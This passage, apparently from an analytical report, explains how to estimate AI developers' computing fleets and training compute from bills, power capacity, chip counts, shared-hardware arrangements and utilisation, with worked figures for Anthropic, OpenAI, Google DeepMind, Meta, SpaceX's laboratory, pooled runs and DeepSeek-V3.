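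Timing explains part of the mismatch, since the bill covers all of 2025 while the memo's figure is for the end of the year, and Anthropic grew very fast during the year. In the first quarter, it spent 251% of its $376 million in revenue on computing, or about $0.94 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. Tom's Hardware gives $2.33 billion for the first half, Sacra $4.38 billion for the first nine months and Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* $7.33 billion for the year. By subtraction, Anthropic spent $1.39 billion in the second quarter, $2.05 billion in the third and $2.95 billion in the fourth.

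Anthropic's spending in the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 implies a run rate of about $12.6 billion at the turn of the year. OpenAI's was $24–27 billion, so Anthropic was spending 47–53% as much. The long-run trends give a similar ratio. Anthropic's spending grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At those rates, a full-year ratio of 42% would rise to about 48% by December.

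Cheaper chips could account for most of what remains. At those run rates, Anthropic paid about $9 billion a year per gigawatt and OpenAI paid $12.6–14.2 billion. If custom chips took 70% of Anthropic's power and both companies paid the same per gigawatt for Nvidia chips, the custom chips would have to cost 41–52% less per gigawatt than Nvidia chips to explain the whole difference. SemiAnalysis estimates a 44% saving for a TPUv7's owner, which falls in that range, though a tenant may not get all of it.

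Trainium2's lower efficiency makes a small difference. Anthropic had 68% of OpenAI's compute measured in H100e, compared with 74% measured in gigawatts. The known accounting difference widens the gap between spending and compute. Anthropic's bill, unlike OpenAI's, includes the cost of chips used for resold models, which is about 10% of its total. Without that cost, Anthropic's spending would be less than 40% of OpenAI's.

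The memo may also be wrong. OpenAI wrote it to persuade investors that it was ahead, at a time when both companies were preparing to go public (Quartz, 2026). This gave OpenAI a motive to understate Anthropic's power. If it did, Anthropic's true power was higher than 1.4 gigawatts, and the mismatch with its spending was larger. An honest mistake could have made the figure too high or too low. For example, if OpenAI estimated the power of whole facilities, a PUE of 1.25 would put Anthropic's IT power at 1.12 gigawatts, or 59% of OpenAI's.

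Epoch AI's estimate of 1.19 million H100e is reasonable, because the sites' power capacity makes a much lower total unlikely. Project Rainier's Indiana campus alone had more than 600 megawatts, and the Mississippi site would bring the total for Trainium chips to almost 900 megawatts. The estimate implies a price of $1.21 per H100e-hour, which is low but believable for a fleet made up largely of custom chips.

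### When agreement is evidence

Two estimates that agree support each other only if they could have disagreed. The estimates from OpenAI's bill and from its power capacity are fairly independent, since one uses reports of its finances and the other uses a count of its gigawatts. But Epoch AI chose IT power partly because of the bill, so some of the agreement comes from that choice. The intervals are also so wide that the two central figures could differ by 30%, as they did for 2024, and still count as consistent.

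Both methods also convert chips to H100e by peak 8-bit speed. If a GB200 were worth two H100s in training instead of 2.5, both results would be too high, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

Chip counts are less independent of the power method than they seem. Epoch AI uses the same Nvidia sales data to count chips and to set the chip mix in its OpenAI power model. It also raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from about 11% to 13% for 2025 because Meta's capital spending had grown, so that spending can't serve as a check on the 13%.

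Anthropic provided a better test in April 2026, when it announced that it was using more than one million Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI's model implies about 820,000 at the end of 2025, based on the memo's gigawatts and the size of Project Rainier. The Indiana campus grew by about 200,000 H100e, or about 300,000 Trainium2 chips, in the first half of 2026, so the two numbers fit well. The announcement doesn't test the estimate for the other half of the fleet, and Anthropic has made no comparable statement about that half.

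When the methods disagree, an analyst can work through the following steps:

1. Put both estimates on the same date and check that they cover the same chips. For Anthropic in 2025, moving from the annual bill to the year-end run rate closed about a quarter of the gap.
2. Divide the run rate by the H100e from the power method and by 8,760 hours. If the resulting price is one that the developer could have paid, given its chips and the dates of its contracts, the methods may not conflict at all.
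3. If the price is implausible, go back to the definition of the gigawatts. Confusing facility power with IT power changes the result by 10–70%, and planned capacity may not be running yet.
4. Count the chips at sites that the developer is known to use. The total can rule out estimates that are too low, but it says nothing about how many chips are elsewhere.
5. If the gap remains, prefer the method whose main input the developer disclosed for the date in question, and widen the range to include the other result. Averaging the two makes sense only if their errors are independent and about equally large.

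## Finding the developer's share of shared hardware

An analyst can estimate OpenAI's and Anthropic's fleets directly from each company's computing bill and power capacity. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceX's laboratory are parts of larger companies that do not publish these figures separately for them. Outsiders can estimate the parent company's fleet, but they must then decide how much of it belongs to the laboratory. That share is *d* in the formula for training compute, and it depends partly on how they define "belongs".

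### Four tests of control

A developer might control a chip by owning it, paying for it, choosing what runs on it, or being able to move it to training at short notice. A company that trains on its own chips meets all four criteria. When other parties are involved, a developer often meets only some of them.

Marin, an open-source AI project at Open Athena, leases its chips. In August 2026 it began training a model with 535 billion parameters on Nvidia GPUs at CoreWeave (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). A grant from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jen-Hsun Huang, and his wife Lori supports the computing. Google DeepMind uses computing capacity allocated by its parent company. Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, was trained on pooled machines. According to Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, dozens of contributors trained it over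 the internet, and most of the machines belonged to people the organisers had not vetted.

| Test | Leased: Marin | Allocated: Google DeepMind | Pooled: Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips? | CoreWeave | Alphabet | The contributors, or companies they rent from |
| Who pays? | The Huang foundation, at least in part | Alphabet | The contributors, who earn rewards through a blockchain |
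| Who chooses what runs? | Marin | DeepMind, within its allocation | The organisers |
| Who can move chips to training at short notice? | Marin, until the contract ends | DeepMind within its allocation, Alphabet's management beyond it | Each contributor, for its own chips |

None of the three developers has any chips under the ownership test, but each has all the chips it trains on under the choice test. The short-notice test distinguishes Marin, which can count on its GPUs for months, from Covenant-72B's organisers, who could not stop a contributor from leaving.

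For a run that has already happened, the right test is who chose the work. Marin's model uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token, and the plan is to train it on 18 trillion tokens. Training it takes about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP regardless of who pays. The short-notice test is better for estimating what a developer could train next, because it leaves out chips the developer pays for but cannot redirect.

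An allocation can be easy to measure if someone publishes the details. JUPITER, a publicly funded supercomputer in Germany, serves hundreds of projects, so an outsider may find no rental bill for a given project. But *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) reports that one copy of a model with almost a trillion parameters ran on 384 of JUPITER's GPUs, each processing about 1,300 tokens a second. The model uses 32.8 billion parameters per token, so each GPU performed about 256 trillion useful operations a second, or 26% of its 16-bit peak. With the number of copies and the length of the run, anyone could calculate the total compute without knowing what it cost, but outsiders have no such numbers for Google DeepMind.

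### Google DeepMind

Epoch AI starts by estimating the chips that Google owned at the end of 2025: 3.73 million H100e of TPUs and 1.23 million H100e of Nvidia GPUs. The median total in its simulation is 4.98 million. After allowing for chips not yet installed, it estimates that 69% of the total, or about 3.4 million, were running, half for Google's cloud business and half for everything else. It assumes DeepMind's share is 35% of the cloud half (0.60 million) and 57% of the other half (0.98 million), for a total of 1.58 million H100e.

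The last column of the table shows how much the result changes when one input goes from the bottom to the top of its 90% range while the others stay at their central values.

| Input | Central value (90% range) | Where it comes from | DeepMind's H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned by Google | 4.98 million (4.25–5.85 million) | Estimated from vendors' sales | 1.35–1.86 million |
| Share running | 69% (55–88%) | Calculated from an assumed delay | 1.26–2.02 million |
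| Cloud's share | 50% (45–55%) | Disclosed | 1.54–1.62 million |
| DeepMind's share of the cloud half | 35% (20–61%) | Guess | 1.32–2.03 million |
| DeepMind's share of the other half | 57% (40–81%) | Guess | 1.29–1.99 million |

The 90% interval for the whole estimate is 1.01 to 2.55 million. Alphabet disclosed only one of the five inputs, the fraction of Google's computing capacity that goes to its cloud business, and this input affects the total least. The guessed shares for the cloud half and the other half are fairly close, so moving chips between the halves barely changes the total. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said that about half of Google's computing capacity would go to the cloud business in 2025, but it is unclear whether she was measuring power, money or operations.

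The guess for the cloud half comes from comparing Google with its rivals. That half contains chips rented to outside customers, such as Anthropic, and chips that run Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models, for businesses. Epoch AI believes that Google sells less AI to businesses than Anthropic or OpenAI does. Anthropic's entire capacity for serving customers was probably below 1 million H100e, so business use of Gemini should have taken less than that, out of a cloud half of 1.6 to 2 million. Gemini's share of the cloud half is therefore unlikely to be far above 50%, but this comparison doesn't show whether it is closer to 20% or 45%.

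Alphabet's spending on shared AI research offers one clue to the other half. Epoch AI puts that spending at perhaps $15–20 billion a year at the end of 2025. If half of it paid for computing at $1 per H100e-hour, DeepMind's research would have used 0.9 to 1.1 million H100e. Google's real cost was probably below $1, which would raise the estimate. But there is little evidence that half went to computing, and Epoch AI itself thinks a result above 1 million may be too high.

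SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure of about 40% of Google's compute for DeepMind's training alone. This is hard to reconcile with Ashkenazi's statement. Training isn't part of the cloud business, so it would take up four-fifths of the half that the cloud business doesn't use, leaving only a tenth of Google's compute for the consumer version of Gemini, search, advertising, maps and translation. Google's advertising business brings in about as much revenue as Meta's, and Meta's probably uses hundreds of thousands of H100e to choose what people see. Either the 40% is too high or the two statements refer to different things.

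DeepMind would have more than half of Google's compute only if its share of the cloud half were larger than everyone else's share of the other half. The central values for these shares are 35% and 43%, respectively, so Epoch AI thinks DeepMind more likely has a little under half. The estimate is too imprecise to show whether DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI, whose 1.74 million H100e is well inside DeepMind's interval.

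The estimate is also a poor guide to changes in Google's priorities. For the end of 2024, Epoch AI gives DeepMind 420,000 H100e (90% interval 214,000 to 775,000), which implies almost fourfold growth in 2025. But Epoch AI had no cloud figure for 2024, so it applied DeepMind's estimated 2025 share to that year with a wider range. Nearly all of the estimated growth therefore comes from the growth of Google's total fleet. If Alphabet had moved a large number of chips to DeepMind during the year, the estimate would not show it.

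### Meta Superintelligence Labs

For Meta, the same method starts with 2.31 million H100e of Nvidia and AMD chips. Epoch AI assumes that 74% of them were running at the end of 2025 and that the laboratory had 52% of those, or 892,000 H100e. The main competing use for the chips is the software that recommends posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, which now relies on large AI models of its own.

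Meta has disclosed too little to determine how it splits its AI hardware between the laboratory and its recommendation systems. In early 2025 it forecast that most of its capital spending that year would go to its "core business", which includes recommendations, rather than generative AI. Suppose 70% of the spending was for AI of all kinds and 30% for ordinary core-business equipment. Recommendation systems would then have received 21% of the total, or 30% of the AI spending, if "most" meant 51%, and 57% of the AI spending if it meant 70%. Podcast commentators guessed in mid-2025 that 50–60% of Meta's GPUs went to recommendations, while SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the compute that Meta added that year to the laboratory. Epoch AI's range for the laboratory's share, 33–81%, is appropriately wide.

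Meta also rents chips, which an estimate based on ownership leaves out. In late 2025 it signed contracts worth perhaps $7–8 billion a year, but few of them had started. According to CoreWeave's accounts for the first quarter of 2026, only two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, each provided more than 10% of its $2 billion in quarterly revenue. Meta was therefore paying CoreWeave at most about $800 million a year, a third of their contract's eventual rate. Epoch AI assumes that Meta was paying all its suppliers about $1.06 billion a year, which adds 91,000 H100e at a price of $1.34 per H100e-hour. The laboratory's total is 996,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 606,000 to 1.64 million.

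### SpaceX's laboratory after the rentals

At the end of 2025, xAI's share of the two Colossus sites was close to 1. SpaceX has since renamed the laboratory SpaceXAI and rented much of the hardware to competitors, so the laboratory's share is now the part that tenants have not rented.

In November 2026, Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* put Colossus 2 at 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s, or about 1.39 million H100e. xAI was aiming for that size in the spring, so the figure may be the planned total rather than a count of running chips. With Colossus 1, the total would be about 1.67 million H100e. Google's contract covers about 280,000 of them, which leaves 1.39 million for the laboratory and the other tenants.

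At full delivery, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month. Reflection AI, a start-up, pays $150 million a month, according to Epoch AI. The number of chips these payments cover depends on the price per chip, so the table uses three prices from the plausible range for Anthropic's first SpaceX contract.

| Price per H100e-hour | Rented by Anthropic and Reflection AI | Left for SpaceX's laboratory |
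|---|---|---|
| $3.20 | 1.39 million H100e | Almost none |
| $4.50 (Google's price) | 0.99 million H100e | 0.40 million H100e |
| $6.12 | 0.73 million H100e | 0.66 million H100e |

SpaceX probably did not rent out everything, because it was still training its own models. If Colossus 2 grows to 1.8 million H100e by early 2027, as Epoch AI forecasts, each figure in the last column rises by about 400,000. The laboratory's share is very uncertain because it is a small difference between large numbers. An error of less than 30% in Anthropic's price could reduce the estimated share from 400,000 H100e to zero.

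The tests of control also give different results here. SpaceX owns the chips and Anthropic chooses what runs on them, but either side will soon be able to end the contracts at short notice. An estimate of what SpaceX trained in late 2026 should exclude the rented chips, while an estimate of what it could train in late 2027 should allow for it taking some of them back.

### Models served by cloud companies

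Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, on chips that the developers probably can't move to research. Anthropic's 2025 bill includes these chips, but OpenAI's does not.

The two companies also record the revenue differently. Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and treats the cloud company's cut as an expense. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20% of the revenue from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has received no share of those sales since a renegotiation in April 2026.

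Epoch AI follows each company's own treatment of shared hardware, and this choice affects its figures by 10–25%. At the high end, adding Microsoft's chips would raise OpenAI's total at the end of 2025 from 1.74 million to almost 2.2 million H100e. In a May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the addition was probably 25% and at most 50%.

The 10% estimate for Anthropic now looks too low. Epoch AI based it on press reports that Anthropic had paid cloud companies $360 million in 2025, about half of the gross margin on sales made through them. With a gross margin of 40–80%, the cloud companies' cut would be 20–40% of those sales, which would put the sales at $0.9–1.8 billion. Epoch AI settled on roughly $1 billion. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) has better figures, from the company's confidential filing. Sales through Amazon and Google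 were $2.16 billion, or 47% of Anthropic's revenue. The fees were $351 million, close to the press reports, but that was only about 16% of the sales.

Tom's Hardware calculated that serving paying customers took at most 44% of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2025. If 47% of that spending served the cloud companies' customers, they accounted for about 21% of the whole bill, twice Epoch AI's estimate. The true share may be lower, since some customers could pay through a cloud company's marketplace and still use capacity that Anthropic runs itself. Subtracting 21% from Anthropic's 2025 spending of $6.8 billion would leave $5.4 billion, or a third of what OpenAI spent, compared with 42% before the adjustment.

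It is best to leave these chips out of estimates of training capacity for both companies, because neither can train on them. Comparisons of how much computing the world devotes to each company's models should include them for both.

### Chips counted twice, or not at all

Several companies can truthfully include the same chip in their figures, and sometimes none of them does.

| Arrangement | Example | Likely error |
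|---|---|---|
| Owner and tenant | SpaceX owns Colossus 1 and Anthropic uses it | 280,000 H100e counted in both fleets |
| Sublet | Microsoft rents GPUs from a smaller cloud company and rents them out again | Up to three companies count the same chips |
| Vendor as tenant | A chipmaker sells GPUs to a cloud company, then rents some back for its own research | The chips count as a sale, as the cloud company's fleet and as the vendor's own compute |
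| Reserved but idle | A developer pays a contract minimum for chips it doesn't need | Idle chips counted as working |
| Rented by a parent | Google rents 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX | Missing from an estimate that starts with the chips Google owns |
| Served by a cloud company | Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips | Missing from OpenAI's total |
| Absent from the accounts | CoreWeave announced a deal with Anthropic in a press release | Missing from a search of company filings |

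Sublets can be large. Epoch AI infers that Microsoft accounted for 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, so most of CoreWeave's business that year was renting out chips that Microsoft might also count as its own capacity. If Microsoft used some of them to supply OpenAI, OpenAI could count them too.

Deals missing from filings can also be large. capefearadvisors put CoreWeave's contract with Anthropic at a reported $6.8 billion, as much as Anthropic's whole cloud bill for 2025, but found no mention of Anthropic in CoreWeave's 2026 filings up to July.

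Idle capacity was probably a small problem for Anthropic in the first half of 2026. According to its prospectus, customers wanted more computing than it had. But an estimate based on bills would not distinguish Anthropic from a company that reserved capacity for customers who never came.

To avoid double counting, an analyst can list each site once, with separate columns for its owner, payer and user, and add up only one column. Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company in its ownership figures and to the tenant in its user figures. Adding Google's 5.0 million H100e to Anthropic's 1.19 million would therefore double-count the TPUs that Anthropic rents from Google.

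The world total provides another check on the user column. Epoch AI's central estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's laboratory and xAI add up to 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. That is 38% of the roughly 16 million running worldwide, assuming chips took one quarter to install. Many other companies use AI chips, so a share close to 100% would have been a clear sign of double counting. The actual share is reassuring, but this check would not detect a few hundred thousand H100e counted twice.

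### Runs on many owners' machines

Anthropic uses chips from several owners and receives all the bills. But in a run such as Covenant-72B, each contributor pays for its own machines, so no single set of accounts covers the training. Lidin and colleagues describe it as the largest run of this kind at the time, and it appears to be the largest completed one with enough published detail to check. Training the model's 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a fifth of what Marin's run needs.

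In each training round, every contributor used at least eight B200 GPUs to train its own copy of the model for 20 minutes, then compressed the changes more than 146-fold and uploaded them. A program called Gauntlet scored the uploads, partly by testing whether they improved the model, and chose up to 20 of them. Every contributor then downloaded and applied the chosen changes, so all the copies matched again. This exchange took about 70 seconds.

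An analyst can reconstruct the chip-hours from the published settings. In each round, a contributor processed 30 batches of 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 11.8 million tokens. Gauntlet chose an average of 16.9 contributors per round, who together processed 199 million tokens. The run therefore needed about 5,500 rounds of 21 minutes, or 81 days without interruptions. The number of chip-hours depends on whom the analyst counts. The costs below assume $3 per B200-hour.

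| Contributors counted | Number | B200-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those whose work entered the model | 16.9 on average | 263,000 | $0.8 million |
| All who were submitting work | 24.4 on average | 380,000 | $1.1 million |
| All who ever took part, as if present throughout | At least 70 | 1.09 million | $3.3 million |

The top row matches the operations that went into the model. The middle row is closer to the compute its contributors supplied, since almost a third of the work they submitted went unused. The bottom row is a mistake, but an easy one to make if the only published number is the count of participants. All three rows assume eight GPUs per contributor, and some had more.

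A contributor who supplied eight GPUs for the whole run would have paid for 15,600 chip-hours, or about $47,000. An analyst who mistook that contributor's accounts for those of the whole run would find about a seventeenth of the run's compute. The organisers' accounts would be even less useful, because the organisers did not rent the contributors' GPUs. If one company had rented all the chips, its bill would have been the $0.8 million in the top row, and the usual conversion from dollars to chips would have worked.

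Lidin and colleagues also report a "compute utilization" of 94.5%, which is the 20 minutes of training divided by the length of the round, not the share of peak speed. The 263,000 chip-hours and 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP imply about 500 trillion operations a second per GPU, or 22% of a B200's 16-bit peak. Using 94.5% for *U* in the formula would make the result more than four times too high.

Plans are also less reliable when contributors are free to leave. Templar's *checkpoint one*, an early progress report on the run, gave a target of at least 1.2 trillion tokens. Participation was lower than expected, so the organisers stretched the training schedule, and the run finished with about 1.1 trillion.

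*Agora* (2026) describes a pooled run in which 669 machines joined and 607 left over about five weeks. Only about 61 were active at a time, so counting every machine that joined would overstate the fleet elevenfold. The machines also had different types of GPU, so converting to H100e requires a record of which ones were present and when. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* describes a model with 100 billion parameters, more than Covenant-72B has, and a utilisation of about 30% on A100s. But Macrocosmos calls it an early training run, and a model's training compute can't be reliably estimated from its size without the number of tokens.

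Teutonic-I, a model with 10 billion parameters, came out of a 70-day contest in which contributors repeatedly trained challengers from the current best version. A challenger replaced that version only if it did measurably better. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I* reports 2,163 duels between a challenger and the current best version, of which challengers won 203. If losing challengers took about as much training as winning ones, more than 90% of the compute went into discarded versions. Adding up the contributors' chip-hours would measure the compute used in the whole contest, which was probably more than ten times the compute behind the final model.

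## From a developer's capacity to the operations in one training run

To estimate *r*, the share of a developer's chips used for one run, an analyst has to separate research from serving customers, and then the final run from other research. Analysts usually estimate both splits in dollars, because accounts may separate serving from research but seldom include the number of chips used for each.

### Serving customers or doing research

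Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 are the best recent evidence of how much of a developer's compute spending goes to serving customers. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. Its cost of revenue, mainly the computing that runs Claude for paying customers, was $2.38 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66% of the total, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

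The $5.93 billion is a minimum because cost of revenue can include things other than computing, such as customer support. But not all of the $5.93 billion is for research. When Anthropic's engineers use Claude to write code, the chips do the same kind of work as they do for customers, but the cost is counted as research.

The split can change quickly. In the first half of 2025, training, research and internal use took at least 52% of the bill. Over the next year that spending grew about fivefold, while cost of revenue grew 2.3-fold. Anthropic didn't have enough chips for everyone who wanted to pay, so the 2026 split partly reflects how it rationed them. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, the company then bought $5 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter to meet customer demand. Serving may therefore have taken a larger share in the second half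 of the year.

Anthropic does not disclose how it divides the cost of its shared chips among these uses, and the choice of rule can greatly affect an analyst's estimate. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reports that Anthropic used some of its Trainium2 chips for training in the evening and paused the runs during the day, when customers were busier. Suppose customers need 60 of a developer's 100 chips for 12 hours a day and 20 for the other 12, and training gets the rest. Serving then uses 40% of the chip-hours. But if the accountants charge serving for the 60 chips it needs at its peak, serving bears 60% of the cost, and an analyst who infers chip-hours from cost would underestimate training's share by a third.

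Cluster size is also misleading when a run trains only at night. A run that has 100,000 chips for ten hours a night over 90 days gets 90 million chip-hours, but counting all 24 hours of each day would give 216 million.

Estimates differ on how much of OpenAI's computing went to serving customers. Press reports for 2024 imply about $5 billion for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion for serving. For 2025, Epoch AI describes the split as roughly even, but its *Can AI companies become profitable* puts serving at 40%. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reports from audited accounts that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for R&D that year and $6.05 billion under cost of revenue. Serving's share of those two amounts is 36%, or 38% if a further $527 million recorded as sales and marketing paid for computing for free accounts.

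The audited payments are the strongest of these sources, but they cover only one supplier and may include more than computing. If the $6.05 billion includes a share of OpenAI's sales, serving used less than 36% of the computing. The R&D expense in OpenAI's accounts, $19.18 billion in 2025, would be a poor substitute because treating all of it as computing would overstate the R&D payments to Microsoft by 81%.

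Epoch AI has also compiled 2025 figures for Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. For Anthropic, it used a press report of $4.1 billion spent on training. It inferred the cost of serving from a reported gross margin of 40%, which leaves 60% of the $4.5 billion in revenue, or $2.7 billion, for serving. The two Chinese companies published their figures when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Serving | R&D's share |
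|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025, payments to Microsoft | $10.59 billion | $6.05 billion | 64% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.93 billion | At most $3.02 billion, including free access | At least 66% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

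For a frontier developer that hasn't published its split, 60–75% is a reasonable starting range for the R&D share. Z.ai's 95% mostly reflects how few paying customers it had, as its revenue in that half-year was $27 million.

Starting from R&D spending also leaves out the chips that cloud companies use to serve a developer's models. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. If serving costs were proportional to revenue, about $1.1 billion of Anthropic's bill, or 13%, paid for these chips.

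### The final run and the work before it

Most R&D computing never goes into a released model, as Denain and Wu found for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai.

For each of the two Chinese companies, the estimate divides the training compute of each released model, in FLOP, by the useful operations a GPU performs in an hour. It multiplies the resulting GPU-hours by a rent of $1.50–3.00 an hour and compares the total for all the models with the company's R&D compute bill. Because developers pay for a model's compute before they release it, the estimate counts models released in a window one quarter later than the period the bill covers.

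| | R&D compute | Final runs | Final runs' share | R&D compute ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |

OpenAI's figure depends heavily on one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated its cost from the size of the cluster (40,000 to 100,000 H100s), the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the rent ($1.50 to $3 an hour per chip). The geometric means of those ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12, which give 185 million chip-hours and a cost of $390 million, about four-fifths of the $480 million. GPT-4.5 would have cost $130 million if all three inputs were at the bottom of their ranges and $1.2 billion if all three were at the top, so that one run could have taken anywhere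 from 3% to 24% of OpenAI's R&D compute.

MiniMax's share is uncertain for a similar reason. Its video model Hailuo 02 could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, but Denain and Wu treat this as a lower bound because they couldn't remove the Hailuo experiments from the R&D bill. Z.ai's true share may be below 12.3%, because its reported bill covers only computing from outside suppliers and the company also has some servers of its own.

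Denain and Wu's main text assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5–20% of a chip's peak speed, but their appendix gives 1–10%. The geometric midpoint of the second range is about a third of the first, so the same amount of reinforcement learning would take about three times as much chip time. This difference matters more for models trained heavily with reinforcement learning.

Earlier work assumed that final runs took a much larger share. Cottier and colleagues, whose cost model covers frontier models released before 2024, assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. The final run would then account for 25–83% of the total, and all three companies in the table fall below that range. But the two ratios differ in scope, because Cottier and colleagues counted the work behind one model, while a company's R&D bill also covers basic research and models it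 never releases. An estimate that starts from a company's bill therefore needs the company-wide share.

Denain and Wu consider whether companies behind the frontier have a higher share for final runs because they can skip some experiments by copying what worked elsewhere. MiniMax fits this explanation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. For Anthropic, which is at the frontier and spends billions on research, OpenAI's share is the closest comparison, but it is one company's figure for 2024.

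A training run can account for a much larger share of a half-year's spending than of a year's. If a run costs 20% of annual R&D spending and falls entirely within six months, it accounts for 40% of spending in those months, if spending is steady. The annual shares also cover every model a company released, so the largest single run accounts for somewhat less. A range of 10–40% for one large run in a half-year allows for both effects, but it is illustrative, and nobody has measured the actual share.

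### From chip-hours to useful operations

Converting a run's chip-hours into operations requires the chip's peak speed and the run's utilisation. For GPT-4.5, 185 million H100-hours would amount to 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP at 30% of the 16-bit peak and 3.0 × 10^26 at 45%.

Epoch AI suggests assuming 30% utilization for a large language model when nothing better is available. Its survey of older runs lists about 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Most later measurements fall between these two figures. In its 2024 paper on Llama 3, Meta reported 38–43% for a 405-billion-parameter model trained on up to 16,384 H100s. Simpson's model on JUPITER reached 26%, and Covenant-72B reached 22%.

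Differences between the models explain some of this variation. Llama 3 uses all of its parameters for every token, whereas Simpson's model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many specialised parts. Those parts sit on different chips, so the chips spend more time exchanging data and less time multiplying. Many frontier models now use this design, and an analyst should lean towards the lower end of the range for a model known to use it.

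Breakdowns reduce the total further. Over 54 days of training Llama 3, Meta recorded 466 interruptions. Of these, 419 were unplanned, about one every three hours. Training still ran more than 90% of the time, so each unplanned stop took at most about 18 minutes on average. Larger clusters break down more often. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would stop about every half-hour, and if each stop still took 18 minutes, the run would lose more than half of its time. Larger runs therefore need more reliable hardware or much faster recovery.

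A developer pays for its chips during breakdowns too, so chip-hours derived from a bill include the lost time. Multiplying them by the utilisation measured while the run is working properly therefore overestimates the compute. For example, Meta's published totals for the same Llama 3 model are 30.84 million H100-hours and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That works out to about 35% of the 16-bit peak over all those hours, compared with the 38–43% that Meta measured during training.

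| Run | Share of 16-bit peak | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 38–43% | Periods of normal training |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 35% | All reported chip-hours |
| Simpson's model on JUPITER | 26% | Periods of normal training |
| Covenant-72B | 22% | Training and exchange of updates |

Using the 8-bit peak for a 16-bit run doubles the estimate, a larger error than any of those above. It is easy to make a similar mistake with Nvidia's specifications, which also list a 16-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second for the H100. That speed applies only when software can skip half of the multiplications because one of the numbers being multiplied is zero. This is rare in training, so using that speed can also double the estimate.

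Statements about whole data centres carry the same risk. Albergotti quotes an Amazon engineer who put Project Rainier's potential at 1,300 exaflops (1.3 × 10^21 operations a second), and says that Claude was running on a million of its Trainium2 chips. That works out to 1,300 trillion operations a second per chip, which is Trainium2's 8-bit speed. A 16-bit run on the same chips could reach only about half that speed.

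Specialists use different peak speeds for the same family of chips. Denain and Wu use 1,513 trillion operations a second, about a quarter below the usual H100 figure, for the one model in their sample trained with 8-bit numbers. The difference hardly affects their result, but an analyst who uses someone else's utilisation figure should also use the peak speed it was calculated from.

### Testing the conversion on DeepSeek-V3

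DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, allows an unusually complete check because DeepSeek published the chip-hours, the model size and the amount of training data. An analyst can calculate the training compute from the model size and the amount of data, without assuming a utilisation, and then use the chip-hours to work out the actual utilisation.

The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, that comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same peak speed but slower connections between chips. At their 16-bit peak, the chips could have performed 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in those hours, so utilisation was 33%.

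Actual utilisation was probably a little higher, because the rule of six FLOP leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another. The chip-hours also include about 124,000 hours of later training on data beyond the 14.8 trillion tokens. Excluding those hours raises the estimate to 35%.

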